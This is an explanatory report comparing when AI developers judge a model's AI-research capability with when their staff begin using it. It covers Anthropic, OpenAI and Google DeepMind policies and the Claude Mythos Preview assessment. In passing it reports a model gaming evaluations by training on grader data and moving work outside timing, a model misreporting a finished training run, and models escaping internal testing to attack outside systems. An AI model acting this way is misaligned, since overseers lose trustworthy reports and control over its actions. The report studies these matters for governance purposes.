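# When AI research capability findings are made, compared with when labs start using the models

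## How a model moves from training to internal use to release

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, test each new one for dangerous abilities. One is skill at AI research, because a model that greatly speeds up the development of better models could change the pace of the whole field. A capability finding is a company's formal conclusion about whether a model has reached a set level of such an ability. People outside the company usually learn of the finding on the day the model is released. By then, the company's own engineers and researchers may have used the model for weeks or months, and AI research is a large part of that use.

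### The stages of a model's life

A new model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other AI models. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but no consistent way of using it. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks a computer can mark, until it behaves as an assistant.

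As developers train a model, they save copies of its weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers use to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The checkpoint that staff first use in March may differ from the one customers get in May, and a test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested. Anthropic reported results from the final snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview by default. For its slowest biology tests, in which human experts probed the model at length, it used an earlier snapshot and relied on automated scores to show that the two were comparable.

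OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different safeguards for each stage. While a model is still a research object, OpenAI contains it in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once staff start using the model for work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. When outsiders get access, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse.

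Of the three stages, internal use matters most for this report. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It commonly starts with a few people trying a checkpoint and reporting what goes wrong, and access then widens to the rest of the company. Anthropic drew on reports from pilot use when it assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview.

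Wide internal use mostly means using agents rather than chat. A coding agent is a model connected to tools so that it can write, run and correct software with little supervision, and a research agent does the same with experiments. Stix and colleagues noted that Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that agents were taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across OpenAI's research teams. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress, since a company can write far more code without getting better models any sooner. But these reports leave little doubt that developers use their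 models to build the next ones.

The time a model spends inside the company before release varies, and developers do not always disclose it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, put it at months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers use some of that time to test and fix the model, but they may also delay release for commercial reasons, because a company gains from a research tool that its rivals lack. Stix and colleagues expected that companies would use some systems internally and never release them.

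Outside testing usually comes late in this period. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government bodies, to check for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. A limited release may come next, and general release is the last step. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped at limited release, offering the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. OpenAI's limited release was brief. Its launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened the model to a limited set of organisations at once and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

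### Thresholds, findings and the documents that report them

An AI research threshold is the level of ability to automate or speed up AI research at which a developer's own policy requires more safeguards or analysis. It is meant to detect a feedback loop in which a model helps researchers build a better model sooner, and that model, also a better researcher, helps them build the next one sooner still. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, raises the concern that AI research alone could accelerate progress until many other threats, such as new weapons, develop very quickly.

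Suppose a developer needs twelve months to produce each generation of models. An ordinary productivity gain, such as a good new tool, might save a quarter of that time, so every later generation would take nine months. In a feedback loop, each generation would save a further quarter, so the next three would take nine months, just under seven, and about five. Those three generations would take about 21 months in total with the loop and 27 with the tool, and the gap would keep growing. After only one generation, the two cases would be indistinguishable because both would have taken nine months.

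A company that hires more researchers or buys more computing power will move faster even if AI isn't speeding up its research. Anthropic therefore looks for acceleration that AI plausibly explains and that seems likely to lead to more acceleration if the trend continues. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up that comes from AI models rather than from staff, computing power or better non-AI tools. It is hard to measure because all of these tend to grow at once.

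In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. OpenAI published a positive finding two months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold in its category for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI had already been using both models internally.

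Each finding is a developer's judgement about its own model. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, makes the decision. The evidence includes automated tests, trials with human participants and outside testing, and is not combined into a single score. When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would have liked.

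Developers publish most findings in a system card, a document that describes one model's capabilities, tests and risks and usually comes out with the model. These cards are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to manipulation, health advice, false statements, alignment and dangerous capabilities, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Its section on internal deployment fits on page 7, and its assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71.

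Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule from its system cards. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the existing picture of risk. A Risk Report assesses the overall risk from the company's models together with their safeguards, and Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. The report covers every publicly released model, as well as internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Each kind of document relies on the other. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, Anthropic based its assessment of misalignment risk on its August 2026 Risk Report. Because the schedule does not depend on releases, the public could, at least in principle, learn about a model that nobody outside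 the company can use.

### Three dates

Three dates fix where a finding falls in a model's life.

- **The start of internal use** is the first day on which the developer lets its own staff or systems use any checkpoint of the model for work other than testing that model.
- **The date of the finding** is the day on which the responsible person or body at the developer formally concludes that the model has or has not crossed a threshold.
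- **The date of publication** is the day on which the public can first read that conclusion.

Outsiders can nearly always find the publication date. They learn when internal use began only if the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview (24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card). The date of the finding is often the hardest to determine, and outsiders may know only that it was no later than publication. Comparing these dates is harder still because staff may start with an early checkpoint while the finding is based mainly on a later one.

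Labs often publish findings about a model on the day they release it, but the two events are separate. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra system card 3 September 2026, the day of the launch, but had already announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model used inside the company may never be released. For such models, Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or from misalignment, than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

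Two proposals from late 2026 would change the order by rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that staff should use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wants the public to have a model for at least 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor. Either rule would leave time for a finding before the restricted use begins, though neither is specifically about findings.

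| Case | Order of events |
|---|---|
| Common order for a released model | internal use starts → finding → publication and release |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity finding | finding → publication (1 September) → limited release (3 September) |
| Riskier internal model under Anthropic's policy | internal use starts → finding → publication within 30 days, with or without release |
| annawang's proposal | safety testing, with time for a finding → internal use starts → publication |
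| Patel's proposal | finding → publication and release → at least 90 days → use in building the successor |

### Why release became the moment for testing

Before selling their products, carmakers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) pointed out that the main risk in these industries is to the consumer. A car endangers few people until it is sold, so testing it before then is early enough.

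METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, accepts that the same reasoning applies to much of what people fear from AI. If the danger comes from criminals who subscribe to a model, or from millions of people relying on a faulty one, exposure begins at release, and testing just before release prevents harm. There is also a practical reason to test late, since the final checkpoint exists only near the end of the process, and a developer that tests earlier may have to show that its results still hold for the version it sells.

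Other industries start their controls earlier. METR points to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules in fields including biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found recurring requirements to evaluate risks and limit access within the organisation. Those rules suit materials that can harm people other than the buyers.

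A frontier model is a product for customers, like a car, but METR argues that it is also a source of danger to the public while still inside the laboratory, like a pathogen. That argument has since gained some support. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped internal testing in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers themselves have begun to tie risk assessment less closely to release. Anthropic's system cards used to have a section called "Release decision process". Anthropic renamed it in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the risk assessment also informs decisions about whether and how to continue training.

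The timing of a finding matters more for the AI research threshold than for most others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon generally has to wait until a model is released or stolen, but the developer's own staff are the people best placed to speed up AI research with a new model, and they get it first. A finding on release day can still determine what safeguards outside users face and how closely the company guards the weights from then on. It cannot change the research that staff have already done with the model, or the training runs that this research has already improved.

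## What triggers a finding under the developers' policies

A company's own policy largely determines whether it judges a model's research ability before its staff start relying on the model. Three such policies define an AI research threshold in detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

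Some large developers have no such threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and listed AI research as a risk in six: these three and those of Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic. Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control.

### How each company words its threshold

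Anthropic's threshold is met in either of two cases. The first is that the company's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as up to five times what those employees cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from 2 April 2026, set two tests for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had to observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automated research was substantially responsible for the faster progress, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

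Anthropic explained the doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a developer that achieved this in one year would have doubled the rate of progress. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough in itself, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken the wording of version 3.0, from February 2026, to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers.

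Version 3.4 made the first test harder to meet. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI, and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could lead to it.

Suppose the easy improvements have run out and progress without AI would have slowed to half its best historical rate, but AI tools restore it to that best rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which meets the first test of version 3.1. Under version 3.4, it would have to double again, to twice its historical best. Anthropic intended this result. It argues that if overall progress is steady or slowing, the trend may well continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of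 "dramatic recursive self-improvement". That is a reasonable target, but it changes the meaning of a negative finding, because Anthropic could correctly report that no model has crossed the threshold while AI accounted for half of its progress.

From March 2025, Anthropic also had two thresholds, a lower one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, it found the lower one hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the whole scheme. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

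OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks.

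An essay from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the lagging indicator comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That estimate is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace equals 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The essay also says that OpenAI never gave a working definition of a generational improvement, and it contrasts the fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's doubling. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against its fastest progress without AI.

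OpenAI could declare a model Critical sooner by using the leading indicator, but it would need a way to recognise superhuman research ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for Critical evaluations in biology and cybersecurity, but its only headings for self-improvement are for High evaluations and additional assessments. The essay instead proposes halting development when an independent body finds that models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. A developer could run that test before giving staff the model.

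Google DeepMind also separates speed from automation. A model reaches its acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. This cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, since a model that cost four times as much as the staff it replaced would hardly count as comparable.

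These wordings partly determine whether a model's use or the finding comes first. Google's acceleration level is worded in the past tense, so a model can't reach that level until people have used the model to develop AI and progress has sped up. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires months of results. Anthropic can make a finding earlier, based on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

### Which events oblige a company to assess a model

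Anthropic used to tie its assessments to training. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The first version had allowed only three months, which Anthropic found led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The current policy has no training milestone. A calendar date, a release, or a judgement about an internal model now triggers a published risk analysis.

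Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy required regular Risk Reports and had a separate rule for models released between reports. When Anthropic publicly released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis. Anthropic did not define "significantly". The discussion could appear in the model's system card. The rule did not apply to a model while it remained inside the company.

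The policy covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it adds significant risk. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. A model used alongside human researchers does not qualify automatically, however heavily they rely on it. Anthropic has 30 days from its determination to publish an analysis, but the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made its determination on 1 May, it could publish on 31 May, three months after first use, and still comply.

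Under version 3.1, an internal model was in scope if it posed significant extra risk under any of Anthropic's thresholds, including those for biological weapons. Version 3.4 counts only misalignment and automated research, the two risks that internal use affects most directly. For both the release rule and the 30-day rule, Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, in a system card or elsewhere, not just those in Risk Reports. This saves it from repeating an analysis for similar models, but it also means that a company that releases often can keep an internal model one modest step ahead of its latest system card without triggering the 30-day rule.

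Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe the company as it was on a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff do not have to add last-minute changes. If staff start using a model just after that date, Anthropic can wait until the next report to cover it. Reports can be up to six months apart, so about seven months could pass between a model's first use and the first report that covers it, unless Anthropic makes the determination that triggers the 30-day deadline.

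OpenAI's trigger is deployment, which can include using an agent only inside the company. Its framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. One example OpenAI gives is agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". Every covered model must go through automated tests before deployment. Together, these rules require OpenAI to assess a sufficiently advanced internal agent before using it, and Anthropic's policy has no equivalent requirement.

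OpenAI does not define "significant" or "substantial", and in unclear cases its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model. The framework is also unclear about the very common case where staff use a model as an agent for some weeks before its planned release. OpenAI could treat either the internal use or the release as the deployment that requires testing. It is required to choose a checkpoint to assess during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

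Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with a possible exception for small trials with trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning about risk, which Google determines by testing checkpoints after post-training runs. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability levels, in case a model crosses a level between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses it further and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the capability level, the plan may be to move the threshold.

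Google DeepMind has a separate rule for internal use. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The current version of the policy defines "high-risk" internal deployments by what employees do with the model. Its two examples are automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure. If a model has reached an AI research level, employees may begin such use only after a governance body at Google accepts the remaining risk. That body must have a safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

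This is the clearest barrier to internal research use in any of the three policies, but it applies only to a model that has already reached a level. Google must establish whether a model has done so before external release, but not before internal use. Google DeepMind may know earlier, because it assesses checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate". The acceleration level depends on past use, so the barrier for that level can apply only after that use has happened.

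Google's lower level may apply sooner. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious harm to human control. High-risk internal use then needs approval too, and Google periodically reassesses the risk and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic has a similar threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Whether a system meets it depends partly on how much people rely on the system and what it can access. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to systems used heavily inside AI companies. It addresses that risk in its Risk Reports, which do not have to appear before internal use starts.

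### Who decides and what the public learns

In all three companies, insiders make the finding. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A review of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

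The policies provide for outside checks, but mostly at the company's discretion. OpenAI has third parties test a model's capabilities when it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. According to the May 2026 essay on OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator.

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its redactions keep outsiders from judging its conclusions. A finding that the model has not passed the threshold therefore removes this obligation, even though outsiders may doubt that finding. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly addressed this by giving the trust the power to request a review in other cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed Risk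 Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Only Anthropic sets itself publication deadlines. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", but it sets no date and does not specifically commit to publishing anything about an agent used only internally. OpenAI could therefore have to make a finding about such an agent that the public never sees. OpenAI published its first system card under version 2 when it released o3 and o4-mini, and reported there that neither model reached High in any category.

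OpenAI has also published much faster than its framework requires. Before it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it announced that it could not rule out that level, a conclusion it said it had reached "last night". A developer can therefore publish a provisional finding about an unreleased model within about a day, at least when it is not trying to measure a slow change in the pace of research.

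Google's framework does not commit the company to publishing findings. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. In practice, Google does publish some findings. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it said some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

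### What a finding changes

How much a trigger matters in practice depends on what the company must do next. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firm rule not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed the entry-level research threshold, the company had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 of its policy separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

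Anthropic now plans measures for the AI research threshold that include keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It recommends that developers across the industry provide strong evidence that they have contained the risks of theft, misuse by insiders and dangerous goals in the models themselves. It promises to delay its own development and deployment to meet such standards only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if every competitor near the threshold has strong safety measures. A positive finding alone would therefore not require Anthropic to restrict internal use. GovAI worried that other companies might use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would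 not fulfil.

At OpenAI, a High finding for self-improvement requires stronger security controls, mainly to protect the model from theft. A High finding for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but the rules specific to self-improvement do not require them. A separate part of the framework, on models that can act for long periods without human direction, partly fills this gap by suggesting a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in any category.

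A Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet determined those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI still referred readers to the 2025 framework and set out the required safeguards in its announcement. OpenAI opened the model to its first customers two days later, so a Critical finding need not delay a release for long if OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards.

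Google recommends security level 3 for a model at the acceleration level and security level 4 for one at the automation level, using a scale by the research organisation RAND on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It stresses that the whole industry would need to adopt level 4. It can accept lower security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because similar models are no better protected. Google requires acceptable deployment safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

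### The triggers compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research threshold** | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI plausibly helps to double the pace of progress | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Acceleration: use of the model has substantially sped up progress. Automation: the model can do any AI research team's work at comparable cost |
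| **Event that requires an assessment** | Risk Report every three to six months; release of a "significantly more capable" model; finding that an internal model adds significant risk | Any covered deployment, external or internal | First external deployment, then major gains in ability |
| **Rule for internal use** | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significant added risk | Tests before deployment of significant agents that substantially advance the frontier | Approval before high-risk use, if the model has reached a relevant level |
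| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed governance function |
| **Publication** | Fixed schedule, plus the release and 30-day rules | With "major deployments", no deadline | No commitment to publish findings |
| **Where the company controls the timing** | When to decide that an internal model adds significant risk | Whether an internal agent is significant enough to count, and whether internal use or release is the deployment | Whether to assess a model before internal use, and which uses are high-risk |

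## How Anthropic reached its finding on Claude Mythos Preview

The timing is unusually well documented for Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic disclosed when internal use began. The company made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. It published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. In the card, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the AI research threshold, which it described as roughly two years of progress compressed into one. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

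### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed these short, well-defined tasks almost certainly couldn't speed up research dramatically, so Anthropic could conclude that it was below the threshold. Passing them was much weaker evidence that a model had reached the threshold, because real research also involves choosing problems and interpreting messy results.

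Mythos Preview passed nearly all of these tasks. In one, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. In another, it made the code for training a language model 52 times faster. Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up on that task as equal to four to eight hours of work. Mythos Preview missed the threshold on one task, writing a compiler, where it scored 77% and needed 90%, the score Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Anthropic published the scores to compare the model with its predecessors and did not base its finding on them.

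Anthropic had to correct the scores even to use them for comparing models. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs. It also discovered that its testing software had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, so it retested Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, without that limit.

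An outside tester, whom Anthropic did not name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview a harder problem from unpublished machine-learning research. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem also had a clear measure of success and quick feedback, which makes it easier to automate than most AI research.

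### What staff reported

Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its tasks. Respondents said the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and check its own work. Anthropic suspected that fewer people would give high answers after discussing the question with it, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

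METR criticised the earlier survey, of 16 staff, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It reported that five of the 16 had at first chosen an option above the lowest one when rating how likely Opus 4.6 was to meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met it. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Following up only on the worrying answers could also bias the result downwards. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

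Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave Opus 4.6 one of the higher answers, and at most five of 18 did so for Mythos Preview. Most of the other measures in the system card show a large gap between the two models, so the survey seems too imprecise to detect a difference of that size. The majority's answer is still relevant because a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace all of Anthropic's research staff, which is one of the two ways to cross the threshold.

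To make the model's limits concrete, Anthropic described three failures from internal use:

- Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial on adapting software from one kind of AI chip to another. The user caught four separate factual errors and kept finding more after asking for checks. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had finished when it had confused the target with the progress so far.
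- Asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations. It ran the simple test that settled the matter only when the user asked for one.
- After optimising a program, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result.

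These examples illustrate the kind of failure that automated scores tend to miss. Because Anthropic picked them from reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Several employees had worked on such weaknesses for months, and Anthropic doubted that better prompting or feedback would generally remove them.

The main reason for the finding was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work and explored what it could automate, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic called the decision informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to others, because the model did so well on anything precise enough to serve as a formal test.

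This judgement directly concerns whether the model can replace researchers, and only indirectly how much it speeds up research. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR pointed out that if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could accelerate massively without full automation. Anthropic acknowledged in April that narrower abilities could have a dramatic effect, but considered this unlikely. It argued that AI research already receives so much talent and computing power that a dramatic effect would need either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones that staff would notice.

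### The slope-ratio test

To look for acceleration directly, Anthropic introduced a measure of how fast its models were improving. The calculation has five steps.

1. Anthropic pools scores from about 300 AI models on hundreds of benchmarks, or standardised tests. Most of the models come from public data compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.
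2. It applies item response theory, a statistical method also used to analyse exams. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on a single scale. In a standard version, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.
3. From its own models, Anthropic keeps only those that set a new capability record, and uses the best-scoring settings of each.
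4. It plots these capabilities against time, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after.
5. It divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

Anthropic can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, so it can compare models that were tested on entirely different ones. If capability rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 points a year after it, the slope ratio would be 2.

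Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and obtained ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. All three ratios show that progress sped up, but the size of the change depended heavily on where the later period began. With the latest breakpoint, the line for the later period reflects little more than the jump from one model to the next.

The benchmarks add more uncertainty because most were too easy for Mythos Preview. Few could measure its capability precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic recalculated the ratio without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the analysis using only the data available at each past release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic concluded that the upward bend was real but that its size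 varied significantly with the method, and it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

Anthropic uses this test mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, which is very unlikely if progress has not sped up at all. If progress has sped up, someone must still find out why. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz remarked that by this standard "acceleration has been detected". He thought Anthropic was probably right about the threshold but was less confident than he would have liked.

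### Why Anthropic attributed the gains to people

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. The most direct was that it could trace the identifiable gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed those researchers, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic kept the advances confidential, so outsiders can't check this, though it told external reviewers more. METR's doubts about how well staff can judge AI's effect on their own work also apply to these interviews.

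Anthropic also argued that the test covers the wrong period. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means that the slope can't rule out that the model affects later ones. A slope ratio could reveal that effect only once those later models existed.

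The third reason was Anthropic's estimate that the productivity gain from Mythos Preview had made overall progress less than twice as fast. Technical staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with the model as with no AI at all (the geometric mean of their answers). Overall progress sped up by less because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one staff reported.

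If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, the power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies progress by 4 to the power 0.19, which is about 1.3. So on Anthropic's estimates, Mythos Preview might have made the company's research about 30% faster. This result depends on the assumed relationship between productivity and progress, which nobody has measured well, and on employees' reports of their own productivity. METR has found such reports unreliable when running randomised trials with software developers.

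During the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries were cases of the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it checked only the positive claims, so it could correct exaggerations but would not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

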